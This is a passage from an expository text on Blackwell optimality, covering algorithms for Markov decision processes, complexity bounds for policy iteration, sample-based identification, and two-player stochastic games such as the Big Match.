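If you know the rewards and transition probabilities exactly, finding a Blackwell optimal strategy means comparing the values of strategies at discount factors so close to one that the ranking no longer changes. You can either calculate with series or with formulas in β, which avoids choosing a discount factor, or choose one that is provably high enough.

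### Comparing series coefficients

Miller and Veinott's 1969 algorithm turns the earlier proof, which works by improving a strategy, into a practical method. It repeats three steps, using the gain, the bias and the later coefficients y₁, y₂ and so on.

1. Take a stationary strategy with reward vector r and transition matrix P, and find the matrix P* of long-run frequencies. The gain is P*r. Calculate D = (I − P*)(I − P + P*)⁻¹. The bias is Dr, and each later coefficient is −D times the one before it.
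2. For every action that the strategy doesn't take, work out the terms of its advantage in order, starting from order −1, until one of them isn't zero. With n states, you can stop at order n − 1.
3. If that first non-zero term is positive, the action is an improvement. Switch to it and start again. If no state has an improvement, the strategy is Blackwell optimal.

Howard's rule for step 3 is to switch in every state that has an improvement, choosing the best action there.

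Suppose the country starts by always investing lightly. It falls to Low and stays there, so its gain is 1.5 from every level. All the terms of order −1 are therefore zero. The biases from High, Medium and Low are 17.3, 6.7 and 0. The table shows the advantages at order 0, first over always investing lightly and then over always investing heavily.

| Level | Heavy, over light | Moderate, over light | Moderate, over heavy | Light, over heavy |
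|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.5 | 2.2 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| Medium | 8.9 | 3.5 | −3.0 | −10.5 |
| Low | 2.5 | 2.2 | −1.7 | −6.5 |

Heavy investment has the largest advantage at every level, so Howard's rule switches to it everywhere. In the next round every advantage is negative, so the algorithm stops.

Hordijk and colleagues estimated that Miller and Veinott's version takes on the order of n⁷ operations, because its kth step solves a system of about kn equations. Calculating D once and reusing it, as above, reduces a round to about mn² operations, where m is the number of state-action pairs (9 for the country). The arithmetic has to be exact, since a rounding error can turn a zero term into a small positive one and hide the terms after it.

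### Linear programming with polynomials as numbers

For a fixed β, the best values are the smallest numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state s and action a. Minimising a sum under linear inequalities like these is a linear program. The simplex method, a standard way to solve one, moves from one candidate solution to the next. Here each candidate corresponds to a stationary strategy, and each move changes the action in one state.

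The simplex method only needs to add, subtract, multiply, divide and check signs. Hordijk and colleagues therefore replaced its numbers by ratios of polynomials in ρ. They count a ratio as positive if the lowest-order non-zero coefficients of its numerator and denominator have the same sign, which happens exactly when the ratio is positive for every small enough ρ > 0. In the choice between A (10 today, then 1 a day) and B (nothing today, then 2 a day), the advantage of B is

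(1 − 10ρ)/ρ.

The lowest-order coefficients are both 1, so the ratio is positive and the method moves from A to B. Every move raises the objective, so no strategy repeats, and the last strategy is Blackwell optimal.

The same calculations can give the best strategy for every discount factor. The method starts at β = 0, where the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward. It then finds the lowest interest rate ρ at which this strategy is still best, using the roots of the polynomials in the calculation. At that rate, another action in one state becomes as good as the current one. The method switches to that action and repeats the search until ρ reaches 0. For the country, this gives the six rows of the earlier table of best strategies, with one level of investment changing each time. Hordijk and colleagues applied the method to a taxicab problem of Howard's with three states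 and two actions in each. The best strategy changes at β of about 0.14, 0.52 and 0.79, and above 0.79 the second action is best in every state.

In 1966, Smallwood proposed a way to find these intervals, but it covers only ranges of discount factors that end below one, so it can't identify a Blackwell optimal strategy.

A single move takes about mn³ operations. Another of Howard's examples, about when to replace a car, has 40 states and 800 variables. Its table of calculations has 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. In 1985 Hordijk and colleagues thought a mainframe could presumably handle it, but they recommended exploiting the problem's special structure.

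### Keeping β as a symbol

Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, apply the ordering of ratios of polynomials directly to strategy improvement. To decide whether an action improves a strategy, they leave β as a symbol and write the action's advantage as a single fraction. They then divide every factor of 1 − β out of the numerator and the denominator, set β = 1 in what is left, and multiply the two resulting numbers. The action improves the strategy if the product is positive.

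For B over A the advantage is

2β/(1 − β) − 10 − β/(1 − β) = (11β − 10)/(1 − β).

The numerator has no factor of 1 − β and equals 1 at β = 1. The denominator is 1 − β, so removing that factor leaves 1. The product of these two values is 1, so the method switches to B.

This works because 1 − β is positive for every β below one, so removing it doesn't change the sign. What remains is continuous and not zero at β = 1, so it keeps its sign on some interval just below one. The method doesn't require finding where that interval begins. In the earlier choice between 1 today and three payments that add up to 0.99999, the ranking last changes at β = 0.9999. But the difference at β = 1 is −0.00001, which is enough to show that taking 1 today is better for β near one.

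Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan prove that the number left after this cancellation is the first non-zero term in Miller and Veinott's series. In the example, that term is the difference between the gains, 2 − 1 = 1. The symbolic method is therefore the same improvement step in another form, but it also works inside other algorithms. Any algorithm for discounted problems that chooses its steps by comparing values makes the same choices at every β close enough to one, and the symbolic comparisons reproduce those choices. A bound on the number of steps that holds for all β therefore also applies to finding a Blackwell optimal strategy. Each comparison adds about n² operations.

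Their unoptimised program solved deterministic processes with up to 100 states in about three minutes on a desktop computer. With random transitions, it took minutes for 10 to 15 states and could take over an hour for 20, because it has to invert a matrix whose entries contain β.

### Solving one discounted problem

If you know that some β is above the Blackwell threshold, you can find a Blackwell optimal strategy by solving the ordinary discounted problem at that β. The choice between A and B has three states, no random transitions and no reward above 10, so by the general bound from the previous section, any interest rate below 1/240 is low enough. The rate at β = 0.996 is just below that. At this β, A is worth 259 and B is worth 498, so B is Blackwell optimal.

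The difficulty is that β may have to be extremely close to one. For a process with 100 states, rewards between −1 and 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, the bound on ρ is about 10⁻¹²⁹. Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator T takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1 − β), so it would not finish in any practical amount of time. Linear programming in exact arithmetic can still solve the problem, because its running time depends on the number of digits in β.

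Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan tested how ordinary software, which doesn't use exact arithmetic, fails on a process with two states. Applying T repeatedly took 0.1 seconds at β = 1 − 10⁻³ and half an hour at 1 − 10⁻⁷. A standard linear programming package gave wrong answers once β reached 1 − 10⁻⁸. Strategy improvement failed at 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, which a computer's usual 16-digit numbers can't distinguish from 1.

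They also calculated the threshold for a simplified model of medical treatment in which a doctor chooses between three doses. Stronger doses make recovery more likely but give a lower reward. The threshold was about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ with 15 states and above 1 − 10⁻²⁰ with 30. So thresholds too close to one for ordinary software to handle also occur in models that were not designed to be difficult.

| Method | What it calculates with | Work |
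|---|---|---|
| Series coefficients | Exact fractions | About mn² operations a round |
| Linear programming in ρ | Polynomials of degree up to about n | About mn³ operations a move |
| Symbolic β | Polynomials of degree up to about n | A symbolic matrix inversion and m comparisons a round |
| One discounted problem | Numbers whose length grows in proportion to n | One linear program |

### Strategy improvement can take exponentially many rounds

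The running time of the first three methods also depends on how many rounds they need. Howard's rule usually needs few, but Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed decision processes that make it imitate a binary counter. If the counter has n bits, the rule goes through all 2ⁿ settings before it reaches the best strategy.

Each bit has a state with a gamble that leads to a valuable state with a tiny probability and otherwise changes nothing. If you keep gambling, you eventually succeed, and the delay doesn't reduce the total reward, which is the criterion Fearnley uses. The gamble is therefore worth as much as the valuable state. But strategy improvement evaluates an action as if it were taken once before returning to the current strategy, and a single attempt improves the value by less than 1. Howard's rule instead chooses from a chain of other states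 that provides a series of small improvements of at least 1. The chain lasts longer for higher bits, so the lowest bit that is still off always turns on first. This changes the values of other states, which resets all the lower bits. Fearnley shows that the example also works for the long-run average reward.

Fearnley's construction relies on random transitions. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Howard's rule can be just as slow without them, even with at most two actions per state. Each extra bit of the counter adds 118 states to their process and doubles the number of rounds. With about 5,900 states, Howard's rule takes around 10¹⁵ rounds. Their discount factor lies above the Blackwell threshold, so the result also applies when the rule is used to find a Blackwell optimal strategy.

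Dantzig's rule avoids the problem in deterministic processes. It finds the action with the largest advantage across all states, switches only that one, and recalculates all the values. Post and Ye proved that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the numbers of states and actions, whatever β is. Howard's rule changes many states at once, each on the assumption that the others stay the same, and Zhong and Ye describe the extra rounds as a price of anarchy. Changing one action at a time doesn't always keep the number of steps low, though. Fearnley cites examples by Melekopoglou and Condon in which rules that choose the action less carefully take 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

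### Is there a polynomial-time algorithm?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length, counting the digits of the rewards and probabilities. In 2017 O'Sullivan and Veinott reported such an algorithm for finding Blackwell optimal strategies. For each order in turn, it solves three smaller problems that maximise either a total reward or a long-run average. Grand-Clément and Petrik count 3(n + 1) linear programs in all, or 12 for the country. But in October 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues wrote that "it remains an open question to design polynomial-time algorithms" for this task.

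The two statements are compatible if the second is about games with two players who take turns, which are the subject of that paper. With one player, the discounted problem is a linear program, and the time needed to solve it grows with the number of digits of 1/(1 − β). Even when β equals the bound on the threshold, that number is at most proportional to n log M + log W, where M is the common denominator of the probabilities and W is the size of the largest reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this argument to show that solving one discounted problem takes polynomial time.

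Nobody has found a linear program that does the same for two players. For strategy improvement in games, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a bound on the number of rounds that is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − β) itself, which can be exponential in n at the threshold. They attribute the difficulty to future rewards counting as much as current ones, so that the two-player counterpart of T may not be a contraction. Linear programming avoids this problem for one player because it doesn't apply T repeatedly. For deterministic games, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, that the running time is polynomial when averaged over small random changes to the data.

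A harder question for one player is whether an algorithm can be strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Such algorithms exist for deterministic processes. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan describe theirs as the first, and one of them takes about n⁴ operations times the number of actions per state, where n is the number of states. But O'Sullivan and Veinott had already announced a strongly polynomial method in 2017, though Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan know of no program that implements it.

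For random transitions, the best bound of this kind that Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan report is an expected running time of about exp(c√(n log n)) times a polynomial, for some constant c. Their algorithm combines symbolic comparisons with a rule that picks actions at random. The bound grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial, so whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists remains open.

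### When the model is known only through samples

Boone and Tuynman ask whether a learner can find the best strategy when it doesn't know the rewards and probabilities and can only take actions and observe what happens. They also ask whether the learner can know that it has found the best strategy. They study processes in which any state can be reached from any other, so the learner can never get stuck.

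Their answer to the first question is yes, for every order of optimality from the gain to any chosen order of the bias, and so for Blackwell optimality too. Their algorithm, HOPE, takes random actions, estimates the model from the observed averages and runs strategy improvement on the estimate, with the shrinking tolerance for ties mentioned earlier. After t observations it treats advantages smaller than t^(−1/4) as ties. Between 10,000 and 100 million observations, the tolerance falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the typical error in an average falls from around 0.01 to around 0.0001. True ties therefore eventually fall within the tolerance, real differences eventually exceed it, and the probability that HOPE recommends a wrong strategy tends to zero.

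The second question concerns rules that stop after finitely many observations and are wrong with at most a chosen probability, such as 5 per cent, whatever the true model is. Such a rule is guaranteed to stop only if the true model has a unique Bellman optimal strategy. A strategy is Bellman optimal if no action has a positive advantage when you look only at orders −1 and 0, the terms that involve the gain and the bias. Such a strategy always has the highest gain, but not necessarily the best bias.

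The earlier example from Boone and Tuynman, with θ = 0, has two states. Staying in either gives a reward of 2. Moving from state 2 to state 1 gives 3, and moving back gives 0. Settling in either state gives a gain of 2, but settling in state 1 earns 2 more in total if you start there and 1 more if you start in state 2, so it is the only Blackwell optimal strategy.

Yet settling in state 2 is also Bellman optimal. From state 2, leaving and coming back earns a total reward of 3 over two periods, while staying earns 4. In state 1, staying for one more period before moving only postpones the loss of 2, so staying and moving tie at order 0, and the improvement appears only at order 1.

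In general, staying in state 2 gives a reward of 2 + θ, so settling there has the highest gain if θ is positive, and settling in state 1 does if θ is negative. No amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0. A rule that stops when θ = 0 must return one of the two strategies. It would return the same strategy almost as often if θ were tiny but had the sign that makes that strategy wrong. So no rule with a guarantee is certain to stop when θ = 0.

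This is true even for a learner who wants only the highest gain, for whom both answers are correct at θ = 0. Boone and Tuynman prove that the models in which a rule can stop are the same for every order. When there are several Bellman optimal strategies, there are at least two for which an arbitrarily small change to the model can make that strategy the only one with the highest gain. The change slightly lowers the reward of every action the chosen strategy doesn't take. It also adds a small chance of jumping to any state, with adjusted rewards, so that the process keeps returning to states it would otherwise leave for good. A loss that occurred only once then recurs and lowers the long-run average. Boone and Gaujal had earlier characterised the deterministic processes in which a learner can identify a Blackwell optimal strategy, in *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic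 MDPs* (2023).

If the Bellman optimal strategy is unique, it is also the only Blackwell optimal one, and it remains so in every model close enough to the true one. Boone and Tuynman calculate a safe distance from the estimated model, and HOPE stops when its margin of error is smaller than that distance. In a known model, a Bellman optimal strategy is unique if it leads to the same group of states from every start and every other action has a strictly negative advantage. The country example meets both conditions, since always investing heavily leads to High and all six other advantages in the earlier table are negative.

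The stopping rule can still take a long time to stop. With the country's rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe distance is between 0.002 and 0.003. At an error probability of 5 per cent, the rule then needs roughly ten million observations of each kind of investment at each level. The safe distance shrinks in proportion to the smallest advantage, so a near tie makes the wait much longer. Boone and Tuynman think it is more promising to look for strategies that are only nearly optimal. If a learner accepts a gain within 0.01 of the best, the choice between the two states no longer matters when θ is a millionth.

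## Does the result hold for two players who take turns?

If two players take turns and one wins exactly what the other loses, a single pair of strategies stays best for every β near one. This is not obvious, because each player's best strategy depends on what the other does, and the best reply could have kept changing as β rose. The result can fail when the players' interests only partly conflict.

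### Shapley's model

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the standard model, a zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and two players, Max and Min. In each period both players see the state and each chooses an action. The state and the two actions determine how much Min pays Max and the probabilities of the next state. Max tries to maximize the discounted total of these payments, and Min tries to minimize it. A decision process is the special case in which one player never has a choice.

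Shapley's own game had a positive probability of stopping after every period instead of a discount factor. Raghavan describes this as equivalent to discounting in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*.

In a perfect-information game, only one player has a choice in each state, so neither has to guess the other's simultaneous move. The players don't have to alternate, because the game can pass through several of Max's states in a row.

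For a fixed β, we can solve such a game with a Bellman equation that takes the maximum over actions in Max's states and the minimum in Min's. The earlier contraction argument still works, because if several numbers each change by at most βd, their minimum also changes by at most βd. The equation therefore has exactly one solution v*. Let σ* be a stationary strategy for Max that attains the maximum in each of Max's states, and let τ* be a stationary strategy for Min that attains the minimum in each of Min's states.

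Suppose Min commits to τ*. Max now faces a one-player decision process in which Min's states have a single action each, and v* solves its Bellman equation. By the one-player theorem, σ* earns v* and no other strategy earns Max more, even with memory or lotteries. If Max commits to σ* instead, the same reasoning shows that no strategy lets Min pay less than v*. So

v(s; σ, τ*) ≤ v(s; σ*, τ*) ≤ v(s; σ*, τ)

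for every starting state s, every strategy σ of Max's and every strategy τ of Min's, where v(s; σ, τ) is the discounted value of the payments. A pair that satisfies these inequalities is discount optimal. Max can secure v* even if Min knows σ* in advance, and Min can hold Max to v* even if Max knows τ*. If there are several optimal pairs, Max's half of one and Min's half of another also form an optimal pair, so the players don't have to agree on which to use.

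*Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (2016) extends this step from one player to two to many scoring rules besides discounting. If a scoring rule gives each player an optimal deterministic stationary strategy in every finite one-player game, it also does so in every finite perfect-information game. But the theorem treats one scoring rule at a time, and each β is a different rule, so the theorem alone doesn't show that one strategy stays optimal for every β near one.

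### One pair for every β near one

A pair (σ*, τ*) is Blackwell optimal if there is a number β₀ < 1 such that the two inequalities above hold for every β between β₀ and 1, so neither player can gain by deviating at any of those discount factors.

Gaubert and colleagues trace the existence of such pairs to a 1969 theorem by Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman about average payoffs. The argument follows the one-player proof but uses pairs of strategies instead of single strategies.

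For every discount factor β, the game has a discount optimal pair of deterministic stationary strategies. There are only finitely many such pairs, so some pair (σ*, τ*) is optimal at discount factors arbitrarily close to one.

Let σ be any other deterministic stationary strategy for Max. Once both players fix stationary strategies, the game has one transition matrix and one reward vector, so its value from each state is a ratio of polynomials in β. As in the one-player proof, the difference v(s; σ*, τ*) − v(s; σ, τ*) stops changing sign at some point below one and is at least zero from there on. The same is true when Min deviates from τ*. There are finitely many deviations and starting states, so we can choose β₀ as the largest of these points.

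Deviations that use memory or randomization don't help either, because each player faces a one-player decision process when the other's strategy is fixed. The pair is therefore Blackwell optimal.

The proof chooses both players' strategies at once from a finite list, which ensures that Min's best strategy does not keep changing as β approaches one. Applying the one-player theorem to each player separately would not ensure this, because that theorem gives Max a best strategy only against a fixed opponent.

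### Stop now or let Min choose

Suppose Max can take 10 today and end the game, or take nothing today and let Min choose tomorrow. Min must then either pay 1 a day forever, starting that day, or pay 15 that day and end the game.

In Min's state, paying 1 a day costs 1/(1 − β), which is less than 15 when β is below 14/15. To Max, moving on is therefore worth the smaller of β/(1 − β) and 15β, and Max compares that with 10.

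| Discount factor | Max | Min | Value to Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10/11 (0.909) | Stops | Would pay daily | 10 |
| 10/11 to 14/15 (0.933) | Goes on | Pays daily | β/(1 − β) |
| Above 14/15 | Goes on | Pays 15 once | 15β |

At β = 0.9, going on is worth only 9 to Max, so Max stops. At β = 0.92, going on is worth 11.5, and Min still prefers the daily payments to a single payment of 15, which would be worth 13.8 to Max at the start. At β = 0.99, the daily payments would be worth 99, so Min makes the single payment, which is worth 14.85 to Max at the start. In the Blackwell optimal pair, Max goes on and Min pays 15 once.

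The long-run average payoff is 0 whether Max stops or goes on, because Min can respond to going on by paying 15 once. Both choices are therefore optimal for a Max who cares only about the average, although stopping brings in 10 and going on brings in 15. The average is enough to determine Min's choice, because it is 1 if Min pays daily and 0 if Min pays once.

We can also find the threshold by looking at one player at a time. Max's best choice changes at a discount factor of 10/11 if Min pays daily and at 2/3 if Min pays once. Min's best choice changes at 14/15, whatever Max does. The game's threshold is the highest of these, 14/15.

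Allamigeon and colleagues prove that a game's threshold is at most the highest threshold among the one-player processes obtained by fixing one player's stationary strategy. Suppose β is above all of those thresholds and (σ*, τ*) is discount optimal at β. Then σ* is discount optimal in the process with τ* fixed, so it is Blackwell optimal there. Likewise, τ* is Blackwell optimal in the process with σ* fixed, so the pair is Blackwell optimal in the game. The earlier bounds on the threshold therefore cover games as well as decision processes.

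### What this added to Gillette's work

In 1957 Gillette removed the stopping probabilities from Shapley's model and studied the long-run average payoff instead. Vrieze's *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* reports that Gillette considered games with perfect information and games in which every state keeps recurring, and that each player has an optimal stationary strategy in both classes. Gillette's proof contained an error, and *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* credits Liggett and Lippman with fixing it.

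If the players use a Blackwell optimal pair (σ*, τ*), neither can improve the long-run average by deviating, whether it is defined as the upper or the lower limit of the averages. The two limits can differ because a strategy with memory can make the running average swing forever. With τ* fixed, σ* is Blackwell optimal in Max's one-player process, so it has the highest gain there. Neyman proves that in a one-player process, no strategy's expected average reward over the first k periods exceeds the best gain by more than C/k, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the strategy. So even a strategy with memory can't raise the upper limit of the expected averages above the gain of σ*. The same argument applies to Min when σ* is fixed.

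Liggett and Lippman thus did more than confirm that optimal stationary strategies exist. Their proof shows that players can find them by solving a discounted game, provided β is close enough to one. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* turns this into an explicit number. If a game has n states and all its rewards and probabilities are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most M in size, it is enough that

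1 − β ≤ 1 / ((n!)² 2²ⁿ⁺³ M^(2n²)).

The game above has four states, counting one for the daily payments and one for the end. With M = 15, the formula requires 1 − β to be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, although 1/15 is small enough. The sharper bound of Allamigeon and colleagues requires an interest rate of at most 1/600, while the true threshold is 1/14.

The number is impractical for direct use but short enough to write down. The same paper shows how to turn a discounted game into a Condon game, where Max tries to reach a target state and Min tries to prevent it. The construction rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After each action, the game continues with probability β. If it ends, Max wins with a probability equal to the reward. Max's chance of winning then equals the normalised value. A polynomial-time algorithm for Condon games would therefore also find Blackwell optimal pairs.

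### Discount factors that depend on the state

*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2010) gives each state s its own discount factor λ(s). In one interpretation, the game ends in s with probability 1 − λ(s), and Min then pays r(s) once. If all the factors equal β, the expected payment is the normalised value.

The discount factors can approach one at different speeds. Suppose play alternates between state A, where r = 1, and state B, where r = 0, starting in A. If both factors are 0.99, the game has a 0.01 chance of ending at each step, and it ends in A about half the time. If the chance of ending is still 0.01 in A but 0.01² in B, the game ends in A with probability about 0.99.

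Gimbert and Zielonka require every discount factor to be a ratio of polynomials in one common parameter t and to approach one as t does. Under this condition there is a t₀ < 1 such that any pair of deterministic stationary strategies that is optimal for one t between t₀ and 1 is optimal for all such t. The proof is the same as before, except that each row of the transition matrix has its own discount factor. The values are still ratios of polynomials, now in t.

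The common parameter matters. Suppose the ratio of the chance of ending in A to the chance of ending in B kept swinging between 1 and 2 as both chances shrank to zero. The value of alternating between A and B would then swing between about 1/2 and 2/3. An option worth 0.6 would be better than alternating for some factors and worse for others, however close to one the factors were.

In the limit, among the states that play keeps visiting, only those with the highest chance of ending the game count. Max's payoff becomes a weighted average of the rewards in those states. Parity games, studied in computer science, are a special case. Each state has a whole number called its priority, and Max wins if the lowest priority that recurs forever is even. Gimbert and Zielonka prove that Blackwell optimal pairs are also optimal in the limiting games. However, a pair can be optimal in a limiting game without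 being Blackwell optimal, as is also true for average payoffs.

### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

In Gimbert and Zielonka's model, the discount factors depend on the state rather than the player. If Max and Min discounted at different rates, their totals would no longer add up to zero, and the proof above would not apply.

When each player has separate rewards, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Singh, Hemachandra and Rao, 2013) studies Blackwell–Nash equilibria, pairs that remain a Nash equilibrium for every β close enough to one.

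For a fixed β, every finite game has a stationary Nash equilibrium if the players may use lotteries. But the equilibrium lotteries can depend on β, even when the players take turns. Suppose Ann and Bob share a machine, which only one of them holds at a time. When Ann holds it, she can keep it and earn 1 that day, or pass it to Bob, which earns him 3 and her nothing. When Bob holds it, he can keep it, which earns him 1 and Ann 2, or pass it to Ann, which earns them both nothing.

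Let Ann pass with probability x on each day she holds the machine, and Bob with probability y. For Ann, always keeping it is worth 1/(1 − β), and always passing it is worth

2β(1 − y) / ((1 − β)(1 + βy)).

So she prefers to pass when y is below (2β − 1)/(3β) and to keep when y is above it. A similar calculation shows that Bob prefers to pass when x is above 1/(2β) and to keep when x is below it.

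For any β above 1/2, no deterministic stationary pair is an equilibrium. If Bob always keeps the machine, Ann passes whenever she has it. Bob then prefers to pass, so that he can collect the 3 again. If Bob always passes, Ann prefers to keep, and then Bob prefers to keep too, which is the case we started with. The only stationary equilibrium is x = 1/(2β) and y = (2β − 1)/(3β). At β = 0.9, x is 0.556 and y is 0.296, and at β = 0.99, x is 0.505 and y is 0.330. Because these probabilities change with every β, the game has no stationary Blackwell–Nash equilibrium.

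The game does have an equilibrium that uses memory. Bob keeps the machine for three days and then passes it, and Ann passes it straight back. Each earns 6 every five days. If either departs from this schedule, Ann keeps the machine whenever she has it from then on, and Bob passes it whenever he has it. A player who departs can then earn at most 1 a day. When β is above 0.6, neither player gains by departing, so these strategies form a Blackwell–Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, memory never improves on the best stationary strategy. *Perfect information stochastic games and related classes* (1997) proves that any number of players who take turns have an equilibrium without lotteries when they care only about long-run averages.

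*Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for a Blackwell-Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. One set of conditions is that only Bob's actions affect the transitions, and Ann's reward is the sum of a part that depends on her action and a part that depends on his. Ann's best action in each state is then the one that maximizes her part of the sum, whatever Bob does and whatever β is. With Ann's strategy fixed, Bob faces a one-player decision process, which has a Blackwell optimal strategy.

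If Ann and Bob take turns, the condition on Ann's reward always holds, because only one of them has a choice in each state. It can fail when they move at the same time. Singh and Hemachandra give an example with two states in which the only stationary equilibrium has one player choosing an action with probability (3β + 1)/(5β + 7). This probability changes with β, so again there is no stationary Blackwell–Nash equilibrium.

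Their other conditions start from a deterministic stationary equilibrium at a single discount factor. It remains an equilibrium at every higher one if either of these holds:

- The probabilities of the next state are the same from every state when both players follow the equilibrium, and a one-day deviation never raises the deviating player's expected reward for the next day.
- The game never leaves its current state when both players follow the equilibrium, and a player who deviates for a day earns at least as much that day as they can expect the next day, when both follow the equilibrium again.

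In both cases, the advantage of deviating for a day has the same sign as G − βL, where G is the immediate gain and L is at least zero. If G − βL is at most zero at one discount factor, it is at most zero at every higher one.

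## What goes wrong when both players move at once?

When two opponents take turns, a Blackwell optimal pair exists because we can choose both strategies from a finite list. When they move at the same time, each player may need to be unpredictable. Suppose Max and Min each show one side of a coin, and Min pays Max 1 if the sides match and nothing otherwise. If Max always shows heads, Min shows tails and pays nothing. If Max tosses the coin instead, Max wins half the time whatever Min does. A stationary strategy therefore has to give a lottery over actions for each state, which makes the list of strategies infinite.

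When both players move at once, they still have optimal stationary strategies at any single β. Each state has a table with a row for each of Max's actions and a column for each of Min's. Each entry is the payment today plus β times the expected value of the next state. The value of the table is the expected amount that Max can guarantee with the right lottery over the rows, and that Min can hold Max to with a lottery over the columns. Shapley put this value into the Bellman equation in place of the maximum. If no entry changes by more than d, neither does the value of the table, so the contraction argument still works.

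The earlier proofs required a strategy that is best at infinitely many discount factors, but there may be no such strategy when players can choose from infinitely many lotteries.

### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the standard example, the Big Match, in 1957, and Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved it in 1968. Each day Max either ends the game or continues, and at the same time Min plays Left or Right. Ending the game fixes the daily payment forever.

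| | Min plays Left | Min plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Max ends the game | 1 a day for ever | 0 a day for ever |
| Max continues | 0 today | 1 today |

Max wants to end the game on a day when Min plays Left, but until then earns more when Min plays Right.

Write λ for 1 − β, and v for the normalised value of the game to Max. If Max continues, today's payment has weight λ and the rest of the game has weight 1 − λ. The table of normalised values is then

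| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| End | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | (1 − λ)v | λ + (1 − λ)v |

If Min tosses a fair coin every day, the expected payment is 1/2 every day, whatever Max does. So v is at most 1/2. To see that Max can secure 1/2, put v = 1/2 in the table and suppose that Max ends the game with probability x. Max then gets

- x + (1 − x)(1 − λ)/2 against Left
- (1 − x)(1 + λ)/2 against Right.

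These are equal when x = λ/(1 + λ), and both are then 1/2. So the value is 1/2 at every β, and Max guarantees it by ending the game each day with probability λ/(1 + λ). That probability is 1/11 at β = 0.9, 1/101 at 0.99 and 1/1,001 at 0.999.

### No strategy is optimal at two discount factors

Suppose Max ends the game on the first day with some other probability x. Min can play Left or Right that day and toss a coin to choose between them every day afterwards, which makes the rest of the game worth 1/2. By the two formulas above, Min then holds Max's payoff below 1/2 by playing Left on the first day if x is below λ/(1 + λ), and Right if x is above it.

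Every optimal strategy for Max therefore ends the game on the first day with probability λ/(1 + λ). This includes strategies with memory, since there is nothing to remember on the first day. The probability is different for every β, so no strategy is optimal at two discount factors, and Max has no Blackwell optimal strategy. Tossing the coin every day is Blackwell optimal for Min.

A stationary strategy for Max can be far from optimal at the wrong β. Suppose Max always uses the lottery that is optimal when 1 − β equals μ. Min's best reply is to play the same side every day, so Max gets the smaller of

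μ/(λ + μ) and λ/(λ + μ).

With the lottery for β = 0.99, Max secures 1/2 at that β but only 1/11 at 0.999 and 1/101 at 0.9999.

As β approaches one, Max's optimal lottery approaches never ending the game. But if Max never ends it, Max secures nothing, because Min can play Left every day. The limit is much worse than the lotteries approaching it because any fixed positive probability of ending the game each day, however small, makes the game certain to end eventually, while a probability of zero means it never ends.

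### Why the values still converge

The Big Match has the same value at every β, so only the strategies cause difficulty. In other games the value is not a ratio of polynomials in β. In an example from Renault's *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019), Max plays Top or Bottom and Min plays Left or Right. If they play Top and Left, the payoff is 0 and the game continues. Any other combination ends the game and fixes the daily payoff forever, at 1 after Top and Right or Bottom and Left, and at 0 after Bottom and Right.

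If Max plays Top with probability p, Max gets p(1 − λ)v + 1 − p against Left and p against Right. The two are equal at the optimal p, and both equal v, so

(1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0, which gives v = 1/(1 + √λ).

The value is 0.909 at β = 0.99 and 0.990 at β = 0.9999. It approaches 1 slowly, because dividing λ by 100 divides the gap between the value and 1 by only about 10.

Bewley and Kohlberg (1976), in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, proved that nothing worse than such roots can occur. For every finite game there is a whole number k such that, for every β close enough to one, the normalised value from each state is a series

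c₀ + c₁λ^(1/k) + c₂λ^(2/k) + …

In Renault's example k is 2, and the series begins 1 − √λ + λ. In a one-player process k is 1.

The reason is algebraic. A list of values and a pair of stationary strategies solve the game at λ exactly when they satisfy finitely many polynomial inequalities. The probabilities in each lottery must be at least 0 and add up to 1. In each state, Max's lottery must guarantee at least the value of that state against each of Min's actions, and Min's must hold Max to at most that value against each of Max's actions. If we treat λ as another variable, a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg lets us eliminate the lotteries and leaves finitely many polynomial conditions on λ and the values. Each value therefore solves a polynomial equation whose coefficients depend on λ, like the quadratic above. Near λ = 0, the equation's solutions are series in a fractional power of λ. Normalised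 values can't exceed the largest reward in absolute value, so there are no negative powers, and the value tends to c₀ as β approaches one.

Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the value of the n-day game, averaged per day, tends to the same c₀ as n grows. But this value need not have a similar series. Renault mentions an example of theirs in which it behaves like (ln n)/n.

### A strategy that comes close at every β near one

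The limit c₀ is roughly what the game is worth to a patient player who knows β. Max may not know β, so we can ask whether a single strategy secures nearly c₀ at every β close enough to one.

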